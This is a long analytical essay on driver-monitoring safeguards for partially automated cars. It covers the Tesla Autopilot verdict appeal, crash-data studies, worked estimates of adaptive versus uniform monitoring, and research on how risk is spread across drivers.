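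The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined the effort to overturn it, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, they want punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, or about $128 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that nothing justifies punishing Tesla when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

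A win for Tesla would not settle how carmakers should design driver monitoring now. Under Florida law, a product is judged by the technology available when it was made, so it helps Tesla's case that few cars had driver-facing cameras in 2019, but that offers little guidance to someone designing a car today. Tesla accepted that some additional safety features might have been feasible and denied only that the law required them.

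The Chamber also warns that large verdicts will act as an "innovation tax" and persuade companies to leave out driver assistance altogether, though such features could save thousands of lives a year. This objection is weaker for partial automation, which lacks the strong evidence of safety benefits that automatic emergency braking has.

### What is lost when a driver gives up the feature

Suppose a group of drivers would have 100 crashes over a certain distance if they drove by hand. With partial automation and lax monitoring they would have 80, and strict monitoring would cut that by a tenth, to 72. But strict monitoring also leads a share *q* of them to go back to driving by hand. The group's total is then 72(1 − *q*) + 100*q*, or 72 + 28*q*. If more than about 29% of drivers give up the feature, strict monitoring causes more crashes than it prevents.

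Now suppose that partial automation by itself has no effect on crashes. The group would have 100 crashes with lax monitoring and 90 with strict monitoring if no one quit. If a fraction *q* of drivers quit under strict monitoring, the total would be 90 + 10*q*, which is below 100 unless every driver quits.

Both calculations assume that the people who quit are typical. If they are mostly people who wanted to use their phones, they may be safer driving by hand than with the automation, and their quitting would prevent crashes. If they are mostly careful drivers tired of false alarms, the people who use the feature best would lose its benefits.

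The argument about quitting depends heavily on whether partial automation prevents crashes. In 2021, HLDI looked for an effect in insurance claims for Nissan Rogues from the 2017 to 2019 model years and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. Claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking than for Rogues without them, and 13% lower for the BMWs and Minis. Adding adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, increased the reduction to 25% for the BMWs and Minis but made no difference for the Rogues. Adding lane centering as well, which completes partial automation, brought no further significant reduction for either group.

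Those claims came from all kinds of roads, including many where nobody would use partial automation, which could have hidden a benefit on highways. So Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied the same vehicles using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only rear-end crashes and crashes from unintentional lane departures, which partial automation might prevent, and calculated rates per mile on interstates and similar roads. She adjusted for the state, the driver's age and gender, the model year and the car's other safety technology.

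At first, the Nissan results looked good for partial automation. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, rear-end crash rates were 49% lower with collision warning and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system. Lane-departure crash rates were 44% lower for cars with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention.

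But Cicchino found the same advantage on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use the system. Below 37 mph, the system's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains the advantage, and it may be the headlights. The differences were greatest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have the better of Nissan's two headlight packages.

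Partial automation had no significant effect on lane-departure crashes in the BMWs. Cicchino could not fairly compare rear-end crashes because the BMWs with partial automation also had more capable emergency braking.

Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but this doesn't show that it has no benefit. The study covered early systems, and its records showed which cars had the feature but not whether it was on. If owners used it for a small part of their driving, a real benefit could be too diluted to detect. An average effect of zero could also mean that partial automation helps attentive drivers about as much as it harms inattentive ones, in which case strict monitoring would be especially valuable.

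Some newer evidence is more favorable. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers by LeBlanc and colleagues (2023), which found that hard braking was less likely with Super Cruise engaged than in manual driving under similar conditions. Tesla has far more data. Its *Article 39*, a summary of evidence supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025 and that automatic emergency braking activated 74% to 84% less often than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features on.

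These figures come from a recent system that was actually in use, so they avoid two of the main weaknesses in Cicchino's data. But drivers choose when to turn the system on and when to take over. If they take over as a situation becomes difficult, some of the hardest moments may count as manual driving. Less emergency braking also doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Tesla publishes crash figures, including a claim of seven times fewer major collisions. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that this claim doesn't hold up once the fine print is considered. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* (2026) reports that a Reuters investigation, which drew on interviews with 11 traffic-safety researchers, found Tesla's safety statistics inflated by a factor of three. Tesla's figures for Europe, covering April 10 to July 26, 2026, use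 a better comparison. According to zecar, they compare supervised driving with manual driving in the same countries, starting from the date each country approved the system. This comparison still doesn't account for drivers choosing when to use the system.

Even if the benefit were much smaller than Tesla claims, quitting would be harmful, as in the first calculation. But a driver who gives up partial automation can keep the features with the best safety record. Emergency braking and lane departure prevention still work when the driver is steering. In HLDI's Mazda study, property damage claims were 13% lower with emergency braking and collision warning alone and 39% lower with the largest package of features, which did not include lane centering.

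A car can also monitor a driver who is steering by hand. Euro NCAP normally tests driver monitoring with adaptive cruise control and lane centering off, so a car that scores well will do this. The worry about unmonitored driving applies more to cars that check attention only while partial automation is on.

Drivers may also pay more attention when they have to steer. In an IIHS survey, regular users of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist said they were more likely to do things like eat or text with the system on than when driving unassisted, according to CBT News' *Many drivers using partially automated vehicles treat them as fully self-driving*. People may underreport such habits, and some may wait to text until the system is on. If strict monitoring leads those people to stop using the system, some of them will text anyway, without the automation to keep the car in its lane.

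## The case for adjusting safeguards to each driver

A uniform safeguard sets the same balance between misses and false alarms for every driver. An adaptive safeguard can adjust that balance to the driver's current state or past behavior.

State-based adaptation works within seconds or minutes. When the car detects that the driver is looking away or getting drowsy, it changes its settings until that passes. History-based adaptation changes thresholds or penalties according to a record built up over many trips. Tesla's practice of suspending drivers who ignore repeated warnings is a simple example. State-based adaptation fails when the sensors misread the driver, but history-based adaptation can fail even when every past reading was correct, because the driver may be in a different condition today.

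Drivers could also choose their own settings. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) calls this explicit personalization, as opposed to implicit personalization, in which the system infers a driver's preferences from behavior. Explicit personalization has the same weakness as Tesla's opt-in recall remedy, since careless drivers are unlikely to choose strict settings.

### Responding to the driver's present state

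The clearest working example is Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), which defines a "high sensitivity mode" for impaired drivers, in which collision and lane warnings, or the car's own braking and steering, come earlier. The scoring rules also cover distracted drivers. For either group, the collision warning or automatic emergency braking must trigger at least 200 milliseconds earlier than for an attentive driver.

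A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 6 meters in 0.2 seconds. Suppose it brakes hard, at 8 meters per second squared, and stops just short of a truck. With 6 meters less room, it would have hit the truck at nearly 10 meters per second, or about 22 mph.

The car has to make this change within 1 second of the driver looking away, but it has to warn the driver only after a long distraction, which for a single glance means 3 to 4 seconds. A driver who looks at a passenger for a second and a half therefore hears no warning, and will notice the change only if something is in the way. This largely avoids needless alerts, although more sensitive brakes may sometimes react to a hazard that isn't there.

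Lane support must keep a distracted or impaired driver from drifting out of the lane, but it may hold back warnings and steering corrections when the driver is attentive. Drivers cannot restore the normal settings themselves. The car restores them when it detects that the driver is paying attention again or, in cases of impairment, by the end of the trip at the latest.

Euro NCAP's scoring gives makers a strong reason to adopt this approach. Of the 25 points for driver monitoring, 17.5 are for interventions, including 2 for an emergency stop when the driver is unresponsive. A maker that only warned drivers could earn at most 7.5. Lane centering is normally off in these tests, so makers earn the points mainly for protecting people who are steering by hand. Still, a maker could use the same monitoring readings to adjust emergency braking while partial automation is on.

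The UN regulation requires partial automation to adapt to the driver's state. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the system may not begin a maneuver, such as a lane change, while it detects that the driver is disengaged or while it is warning the driver about disengagement. The car keeps steering within its lane, so the driver temporarily loses only the riskier part of the feature.

Tesla has asked for an exemption from this rule for Full Self-Driving. It reports that its monitoring had warned the driver in the previous 7 seconds in only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America, and it takes this as proof that drivers are attentive. But that is still about 13 million lane changes. The low percentage also suggests that obeying the rule would be a small burden, since the car would have to delay perhaps one lane change in 40. Tesla might reply that some of those can't safely wait, for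 instance when a lane is ending.

Halin and colleagues would go further and adjust how much of the driving the car does. In their framework, the driver's deficit runs from 0, for someone fully able to drive, to 1, for someone who can contribute nothing. The car has a similar deficit, based on how much automation it can offer. Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives a cumulative deficit. If this is positive, the driver and car together cannot handle the driving. A tired driver with a deficit of 0.6 in a car with a deficit of 0.5 scores 0.1, so the car should take precautions, such as making a safe stop. The same driver in a more capable car, with a deficit of 0.3, scores −0.1.

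That second result is troubling for partial automation because the car would have to compensate for a drowsy driver, though it was designed to depend on an alert one. Halin and colleagues themselves caution that more automation may reduce the driver's involvement, and they have yet to work out how to measure the quantities in their framework.

### Learning from a driver's record

Designers who adjust safeguards to each driver's history have to decide how much weight to give a short record. A driver with one escalation in the first 50 miles has a rate of 20 per 1,000 miles, but may just have been unlucky. The usual statistical remedy is to start every driver's estimate at the fleet average and move it toward the driver's own rate as the miles accumulate.

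In this example, which uses invented numbers, drivers average 6 escalations, or unanswered attention reminders, per 1,000 miles. Individual rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for rates because it excludes negative values. Its shape parameter is 0.5, which implies large differences between drivers. Half of them have rates below about 2.7, and about one in six has a rate above 12.

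Dividing the shape by the average rate gives 0.5 / 0.006, or about 83 miles. The starting assumption therefore carries the same weight as a record of half an escalation in 83 miles. If a driver then has *n* escalations in *m* miles, and these occur at random at a steady rate, the new estimate is:

(0.5 + *n*) / (83.3 + *m*) escalations per mile

For a driver with 8 escalations in 500 miles, the estimated rate is 8.5 / 583.3, or about 14.6 escalations per 1,000 miles. For a driver with none over the same distance, it is 0.5 / 583.3, or about 0.9.

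| Miles driven | Escalations | Driver's own rate per 1,000 miles | Estimated rate per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none yet | 6.0 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 1 | 20 | 11.3 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 3 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 500 | 8 | 16 | 14.6 |

A designer might shorten the delay before the first reminder for anyone whose estimate exceeds 12, twice the fleet average. That rule would apply to the driver with 8 escalations in 500 miles but not to the one with a single escalation in 50 miles. New drivers, who have no record, would be treated as average, which is a sensible starting point.

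The result depends heavily on how much drivers differ. If they were much more alike, with a shape parameter of 10, the estimates after 500 miles would be about 8.3 for the driver with 8 escalations and 4.6 for the one with none. Their records would then be a poor reason to treat the two very differently.

### Models trained on one driver

Adaptation can also change how the car interprets a driver's signals. The same heart rate might be normal for one person and a sign of stress in another, so a model trained on many people may misread both.

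Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals*, tested this on public highways. Four men supervised a partly automated Toyota Prius while wearing a wristband that recorded heart rate, skin temperature, movement and skin conductance. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios that varied where they looked, whether they held the wheel and whether something unexpected happened. The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and trained models to sort these into four levels of awareness.

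Models trained and tested on the same driver were right 92.7% of the time on average, while models trained on the other three drivers were right 54% of the time. When the training data included the tested driver and two others, accuracy was between 82% and 91%. Including some data on the driver therefore gave most of the improvement, even when the model was also trained on other people.

The 92.7% figure is probably too high. A new 30-second window began every 3 seconds, so neighboring windows shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random. Many test windows would therefore have been nearly identical to windows in the training data. The test on unfamiliar drivers had no such overlap, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two approaches. Each man also took part in only one intensive session, so the study can't show whether a model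 trained on one day would still work on another. The study provides reasonable evidence that people's bodies differ, but it tested only four volunteers wearing wristbands, and its results may not apply to production cars that monitor drivers with cameras.

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what a monitoring system should do when it is unsure. The system uses cabin video, heart rate and skin conductance to judge whether the driver is under high or low demand, and a second component estimates the probability that this judgment is correct. If the probability is too low, the system withholds its judgment and triggers a cautious intervention, such as a warning. The researchers penalize missing a driver under high demand more heavily than other mistakes.

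This reduced dangerous misses from 17.4% to about 5%. Cases in which the system withholds judgment no longer count as misses, however, so its ability to recognize drivers' states improved less than the drop implies. Some of the resulting interventions will go to drivers who are fine, so part of the gain comes from accepting more false alarms. Qiu and colleagues also found that thresholds chosen on one set of data did not work well on other data for the groups the system served worst.

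That finding is a problem for safeguards that adapt to a driver's history. If a camera often misreads drivers with narrow eyes, they get extra alerts under a uniform safeguard, but under a history-based one they also get a bad record and stricter treatment because of it. Euro NCAP requires monitoring to work for a range of ages, skin tones and eyelid openings. Counting escalations instead of reminders also helps, since an attentive driver can usually respond to a mistaken reminder before it escalates, although this fails if the camera still can't find the driver's eyes.

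### Whether good behavior should loosen the safeguards

Under a tighten-only rule, every driver starts with safeguards at a strict minimum, or floor. The safeguards can become stricter based on the driver's record, but never looser than the floor. The alternative also relaxes them for drivers with good records.

In the worked example, relaxing safeguards looks fairly safe for drivers with no escalations in 500 miles, since fewer than one in 100 of them would have a true rate above the fleet average. These drivers also have the most reason to resent needless alerts, and a tighten-only rule leaves them at the floor. Such a rule can still help them indirectly, because a designer who knows that the worst drivers will soon face stricter settings may be willing to set the floor a little lower.

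The main argument for allowing the rule only to tighten safeguards is that wrongly relaxing them is more dangerous. An inattentive driver would get fewer alerts, which also endangers people outside the car, whereas wrongly tightening safeguards would give an attentive driver some extra alerts.

Relaxing the limit can also make the driver's record, on which that decision depends, unreliable. A driver who gets a reminder after looking away for 5 seconds instead of 3 will trigger fewer reminders with the same habits. The record then improves even if the driver doesn't, and a driver who is getting worse may keep the looser setting for a long time. To avoid this, the car would have to keep counting glances longer than 3 seconds, even if it gave no reminder.

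Tesla planned to relax a safeguard for experienced drivers. On December 31, 2022, a Twitter user proposed letting drivers with more than 10,000 miles on Full Self-Driving turn off the "steering wheel nag", the alert telling them to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan." NHTSA asked Tesla for more information and connected its questions to the Autopilot investigation, according to Shepardson (2023).

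The proposal rewarded mileage rather than good behavior. Under the formula above, a driver with 150 escalations in 10,000 miles would have an estimated rate of about 15 per 1,000 miles. That is slightly worse than the estimate for the driver with 8 in 500 miles, yet the higher-mileage driver would still have qualified.

In July 2023, NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer questions about an Autopilot setting that let people drive for extended periods without prompts to apply force to the wheel. The letter from the agency's acting chief counsel (Donaldson, 2023) does not mention the 10,000-mile threshold, so this may not have been the change Musk had promised, but NHTSA's objection would apply to both. The agency feared that a "relaxation of controls" would make drivers less attentive. It also feared that more people would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it, so a setting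 meant only for selected drivers may reach others.

Donaldson asked how Tesla had decided which cars or owners were eligible, how many had the setting switched on, what the company had learned from driving with it, and whether there had been any crashes or near misses. Any maker should be able to answer these questions before relaxing monitoring for good drivers. Tesla's Autopilot recall came five months after Donaldson's questions.

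Musk has since suggested relaxing safeguards according to the situation. When asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, he answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Safety experts told the magazine that doing so was illegal. Relaxing safeguards this way also depends on the car detecting when the driver isn't needed, and a car that could do so reliably would have little need for constant supervision.

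Better sensors are a sounder reason to drop an alert than a driver's mileage. In its exemption request, Tesla proposes to withhold hands-on-wheel requests as long as the car can monitor the driver visually. This would spare drivers the alerts whatever their mileage, and the alerts could resume whenever the camera could not see the driver. The safety of the approach depends on the camera, which some drivers have learned to fool.

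### What a good record can miss

A good record does not show that today's driver is sober or awake. An estimated rate of 0.9 escalations per 1,000 miles could describe someone who is slightly inattentive on every trip, or someone who has no escalations on 49 trips out of 50 and a rate of 45 on the other, when exhausted. On that trip, the second driver is more dangerous than the driver with 8 escalations usually is.

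A car can use both kinds of adaptation, so that a good record never exempts anyone from a response to drowsiness, but it may not detect the problem quickly. Euro NCAP allows a system up to 10 minutes of driving at 50 km/h or more, from the start of each trip, to learn to detect drowsiness or intoxication. At 50 km/h, a drunk driver could travel more than 8 kilometers before the system had to detect the impairment. During those first minutes, only the standard settings protect the driver, which is a good reason not to relax them because of past trips.

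Experience can also make drivers worse. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, cites two studies. Dunn and colleagues found that drivers with prior experience of assisted driving were almost twice as likely to be distracted with the system on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues found that the longer people used such systems, the more disengaged they became, and the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. Drivers may use the system mostly where driving is easy, which could explain part of the first result. Even so, the findings fit older research on complacency and are a strong reason not to relax safeguards after a set number of miles.

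A record can reveal this decline if it gives more weight to recent driving. Suppose a driver covers 5,000 miles without an escalation and then has 8 in the next 500. The estimate over the whole record is only 1.5 per 1,000 miles, which still looks excellent. If the car counts only the last 500 miles, the estimate is 14.6. But with such a short record, an unlucky week will sharply raise a careful driver's estimate.

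Shared cars cause a different error. If a couple each drive 250 miles, one with 8 escalations and the other with none, a car that keeps a single record gives both an estimated rate of 14.6. Separate records would give 25.5 for the careless driver and 1.5 for the careful one. With a single record, a tighten-only rule would be somewhat stricter than necessary for the careful partner, while a rule that also relaxes could let a borrower inherit looser settings that the owner had earned. The car could keep separate profiles and apply the floor to anyone it didn't recognize, but people lend the keys and phones that would identify them, and recognizing faces means collecting more personal data.

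Some drivers will try to improve their scores. The driver with 8 escalations in 500 miles could get back to the fleet average by driving about 830 more miles without an escalation, and those could be easy highway miles. Drivers who fool the camera are harder to deal with because their records are clean. Shepardson reports that Krishnamoorthi has asked whether NHTSA has evaluated Tesla's safeguards against blocked cameras, sunglasses and hats.

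A maker can respond to a blocked camera by tightening the safeguards. The UN regulation already lets the system start only if it can monitor the driver for disengagement. A tighten-only rule also limits what drivers can gain by cheating, since even a perfect score can't loosen the safeguards below the minimum. Drivers would still have a reason to cheat, to avoid stricter settings, and neither measure detects a trick that the system registers as attention.

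### How much the car needs to know

These approaches need very different amounts of personal data. State-based adaptation can use a reading for a few seconds and discard it. The worked example needs only two running totals, miles and escalations, which the car could store without sending them to the maker. An insurer, or a lawyer after a crash, might still be interested in those totals.

Models trained on one driver require much more data. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues collected video and physiological recordings but did not release the full raw data, because they could not completely anonymize the signals without damaging them. They suggest that a car could start with a general model and gradually train a personal one as it gathers data from its driver. This would solve the problem of having no data on new drivers, but the car would also collect intimate recordings from everyone who used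 the feature, including the great majority who might never have needed stricter monitoring.

Keeping less data also has a drawback for drivers. If the car stores only the totals, someone who gets stricter settings because the camera misread them has no recording to prove the mistake.

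## Whether a few drivers account for most of the risk

Adjusting safeguards to each driver is worthwhile only if some drivers are much more dangerous than others and remain so over time. If they are, a carmaker can concentrate on those drivers and change little for everyone else. If the danger comes from nearly all users, a stricter standard for everyone will prevent more crashes. Researchers have studied this closely in ordinary driving but have much less evidence on partial automation.

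### A tenfold difference between drivers

The best-known figures come from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which researchers recorded everyday driving in the early 2000s with cameras and sensors fitted to about 100 American cars. In 2013, Guo and Fang used the recordings to calculate each driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes, then sorted the drivers into three groups with a clustering method.

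Their rates also show roughly how much each group contributes to the total. Suppose 100 drivers each cover 1,000 miles. The 6 high-risk drivers would have about 24 crashes and near-crashes (6 × 3.95). The 12 moderate-risk drivers would have 21, and the other 82 would have 32.

| Group | Share of drivers | Crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 miles | Share of the total, at equal mileage |
|---|---|---|---|
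| High risk | about 6% | 3.95 | 31% |
| Moderate risk | about 12% | 1.75 | 27% |
| Low risk | the rest | 0.39 | 42% |

*Decision-adjusted driver risk predictive models using kinematics information* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives a much higher figure for the same analysis: 6% of drivers accounted for 65% of crashes and near-crashes. The rates in the table produce that result only if each high-risk driver covered about four times as many miles as the others. That would be unusual, so 31% seems the safer estimate.

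These numbers give some support to adaptive safeguards. A high-risk driver has a crash or near-crash about every 250 miles, and a low-risk driver about every 2,600. If a carmaker could bring the high-risk 6% down to the low-risk rate, total crashes and near-crashes would fall by 28% without extra alerts for anyone else. A uniform safeguard would have to cut every driver's rate by 28% to do as well. But this assumes that the carmaker finds every high-risk driver and brings all of them down to the low-risk rate. Mao and colleagues cite a simulation in which restraining the riskiest 4% to 12% of drivers reduced crashes by 9% to 27%, depending on traffic.

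In the same data, low-risk drivers account for more crashes and near-crashes than either of the other groups because there are so many of them. A safeguard that acted only on the worst 6% of drivers would leave more than two-thirds of these events unaffected.

The 6% are not necessarily a distinct type of person. The clustering method produces as many groups as the analyst specifies, whether or not there are real gaps between them, and a smooth range of drivers can give much the same result. The gamma distribution used earlier to estimate individual escalation rates has no separate groups, yet the top 6% of drivers in it account for about 32% of the total. Any line between dangerous drivers and the rest may therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and moving it slightly could change how a safeguard treats many people.

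The study is also limited by its small sample, six percent of which is only about half a dozen people, and near-crashes far outnumber crashes in recordings of this kind. More importantly, everyone was driving by hand, so the riskiest drivers in the study may not be the ones who would stop watching the road when the car steers for them.

### Bad drivers and unlucky ones

Crashes are so rare that chance alone will make a few people look responsible for all of them. Mao and colleagues analyzed 1,149 crashes, many of them minor, among 3,440 drivers in the Second Strategic Highway Research Program, a later and much larger American project that recorded more than 3,500 drivers. The 810 drivers who crashed at least once, 23.5% of those analyzed, accounted for every crash. But if all the drivers had been equally risky and the same number of crashes had happened at random, only about 28% of them would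 have crashed.

Drivers do differ by more than luck. *Behavior-based Predictive Safety Analytics* (Engström, Miller and colleagues, 2019) examined 2,458 drivers from the same project and found clear differences in how often they crashed or nearly crashed. Its statistical models identified drivers who had either kind of event fairly well, but identified those who crashed less well. A carmaker trying to target dangerous drivers would face the same difficulty.

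A related problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of people selected for an extreme result to be closer to average the next time. A driver who has several near-crashes in a month is probably riskier than most but has probably also been unlucky, and the bad luck is unlikely to continue. Mao and colleagues point out that this makes past crashes a less reliable guide to future ones.

Suppose a carmaker monitors 1,000 drivers, of whom 60 are high-risk, 120 moderate-risk and 820 low-risk, and their crashes and near-crashes occur at random at Guo and Fang's rates in the table. If the carmaker flags everyone who has at least two of these events in the first 500 miles, it will flag about 75 people on average, of whom 35 are high-risk, 26 moderate-risk and 14 low-risk. More than half of the flagged drivers are not high-risk, and the carmaker misses 25 of the 60 who are.

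Over the next 500 miles, the flagged drivers will average about 1.3 crashes and near-crashes each, down from about 2.5, even if none of them drives any differently. If the carmaker had penalized them, the penalty would appear to have cut their incidents in half. To find out whether it had worked, the carmaker would need to compare them with similar drivers who were flagged but not penalized.

A longer record makes high-risk drivers much easier to identify. If the carmaker waits for 5,000 miles and flags everyone with at least 14 crashes and near-crashes, it will catch about 56 of the 60 high-risk drivers and wrongly include about 7 moderate-risk ones. But many people use partial automation only occasionally and would take a long time to cover 5,000 miles with it on. Over those miles, the high-risk drivers would have nearly 1,200 crashes and near-crashes between them.

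Counting more frequent events is another way to get a usable record sooner. Guo and Fang found that a driver's rate of critical incidents, which are less serious than near-crashes, was a good predictor of membership in the high-risk group. Unanswered attention reminders might serve the same purpose in a partly automated car, if the drivers who ignore them are also the ones who crash. A study described in IIHS's *Distracted driving* gives some reason to expect this. It monitored drivers continuously for a year, and those who spent the largest share of their driving time using a phone also had the highest rates of crashes and near-crashes.

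### Whether the worst drivers improve with practice

Designers could relax strict safeguards after the first few months if the riskiest drivers were merely inexperienced. Guo, Simons-Morton and colleagues (2014) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers for 18 months in *Variability in Crash and Near-Crash Risk among Novice Teenage Drivers*. The group's overall rate of crashes and near-crashes fell from 9.2 per 10,000 kilometers in the first three months to 5.8 in the last three.

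The improvement was very uneven. The 13 low-risk teenagers started at a rate of 2.0 and had little room to improve. The rate for the 16 moderate-risk teenagers fell from 8.8 to 5.1, mostly after six months, and this was the only statistically significant decline. The rate for the 13 high-risk teenagers fell from 19.8 to 15.5, but only because of two extreme cases. Without them, it rose slightly, from 11.5 to 13.9.

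This is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers sorted the teenagers by their rates over the whole 18 months. Someone who started badly but improved quickly would have had a lower overall rate and might have ended up in the moderate group. The sorting itself would therefore tend to produce a high-risk group that showed little improvement. Still, the gap between the groups is probably too wide to be due to chance, and the study gives designers no reason to expect that practice will reform the worst drivers.

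A personality questionnaire would not have identified these teenagers in advance either. According to the abstract of *Variability in Crash/Near-Crash Risk Among Novice Drivers* (2014), the three groups had indistinguishable personality characteristics. Guo and Fang found a link between personality and risk in the 100-Car drivers, so the evidence is mixed, but a carmaker would do better to judge risk by how people drive.

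### Distraction among people using partial automation

The most detailed evidence on partial automation comes from *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each and told them to drive as they would in their own cars. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts watched cabin video from highway driving and recorded when drivers were using both their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as using a phone, pressing buttons, eating or grooming.

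Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the participants into three groups. The 10 people in group A drove before either update. The 10 in group B drove after the first update, which kept the automatic steering on more continuously, and the 9 in group C drove after the second, which made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on distracting activities.

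| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

At first, groups A and B were distracted less often with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but by the second half of the month their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. Group C was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. Its drivers had been recruited because they did a lot of highway driving, and their training had emphasized the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had emphasized its limits. Any of these differences, or the new software, could explain group C's behavior.

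The results suggest that inattention under automation is widespread. By the end of the month, distraction was more common with Pilot Assist than without it in all three groups. The groups included people with quite different driving habits, so this result would be surprising if the system affected only a rare type of careless driver.

But the numbers are weaker than they appear. Groups A and B barely used Pilot Assist, and group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people, so one long distraction could have changed it noticeably. Group C's figures are much more reliable because it supplied about 26 of the study's 31 or so hours with the system on. However, the analysts counted holding a phone as a distraction even if the driver was looking at the road, so the 30% figure is not the share of time these drivers spent looking away. Group C spent about a quarter of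 its time with Pilot Assist using a phone or the car's controls, but less than 1% manipulating a phone.

Group averages also don't show how distraction is distributed within a group. Nine drivers who were each distracted a third of the time would give the same average as three who were always distracted and six who never were. In the study, when group C used adaptive cruise control in the second half of the month, a single participant who liked to steer with a leg accounted for 87% of the time that the analysts recorded as hands-free.

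The most extreme behavior may be concentrated among far fewer drivers than ordinary distraction is. In a companion study of 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot, one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The contrast was similar for manual driving in *Prevalence and Profiles of Risky Driving Behavior Among US Teenagers*, a survey in which 36 of the 267 respondents formed a high-risk group that accounted for most of the risky behavior. Yet 56% of the low-risk group had also done something risky, such as texting at the wheel, in the previous 30 days. Because the low-risk group was much larger, it included roughly three-quarters of the teenagers who admitted to any risky driving.

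Newer research on partial automation has larger samples but still does not show how much drivers differ. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of recordings of everyday driving. It found that drivers more often did things other than driving, and spent a greater share of the time on them, when partial automation was on than when it was available but off. This strengthens the case that the average driver becomes less attentive.

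Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking back control. Their released files include video of the road but not of the driver, so other researchers can't use them to tell which drivers were watching the road.

Some evidence also suggests that serious misuse is not common. Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, studied 47 vehicles and saw signs of possible misuse, but left its prevalence to future work. Safe-D, the university research center that published the study, interpreted the findings as a sign that excessive misuse may be rarer than expected. This is compatible with the Volvo results, since eating a sandwich at the wheel is much less serious than going to sleep.

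### The prevention paradox

Doctors face a similar choice between treating the people at highest risk and trying to lower everyone's risk a little. In 1981 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the "prevention paradox", in which a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. This happens because many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Many heart attacks happen to people whose cholesterol is not unusually high.

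Suppose better driver monitoring cut everyone's rate of crashes and near-crashes by 20%. At Guo and Fang's rates, a low-risk driver would avoid one such event about every 13,000 miles, roughly a year of driving for many Americans. Most of these would have been near-crashes, and the driver would never know which ones the monitoring had prevented, but would notice the needless alerts. Low-risk drivers could reasonably feel that they were getting little in return, even though 42% of the prevented events would have been theirs.

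The paradox explains why careful drivers might resent a strict safeguard even when it is worth having. Whether strictness is worthwhile still depends on how many crashes the alerts prevent and how many people stop using the system because of them. The calculation also has to include people outside the car, since a driver who looks up in time may save a pedestrian, whereas a pill to prevent a heart attack mainly benefits the person who takes it.

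Rose also distinguished between why one person gets sick rather than another and why a whole population has a high rate of sickness. Similarly, temperament and habit may explain why one driver is more distracted than another. But if people in general watch less closely when the car steers itself, the feature raises the risk for all of them, and picking out the worst drivers would not change that.

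Partial automation could strengthen or weaken the case for targeting high-risk drivers, depending on whose risk it raises. If it doubled every driver's rate of crashes and near-crashes, the high-risk 6% would still account for 31% of the total. If it added 0.5 per 1,000 miles to every driver's rate, their share would fall to 21%, and low-risk drivers would account for 58%. If it doubled the rate for the high-risk group alone, that group's share would rise to 47%. These effects are hypothetical, and nobody has established which is closest to the truth.

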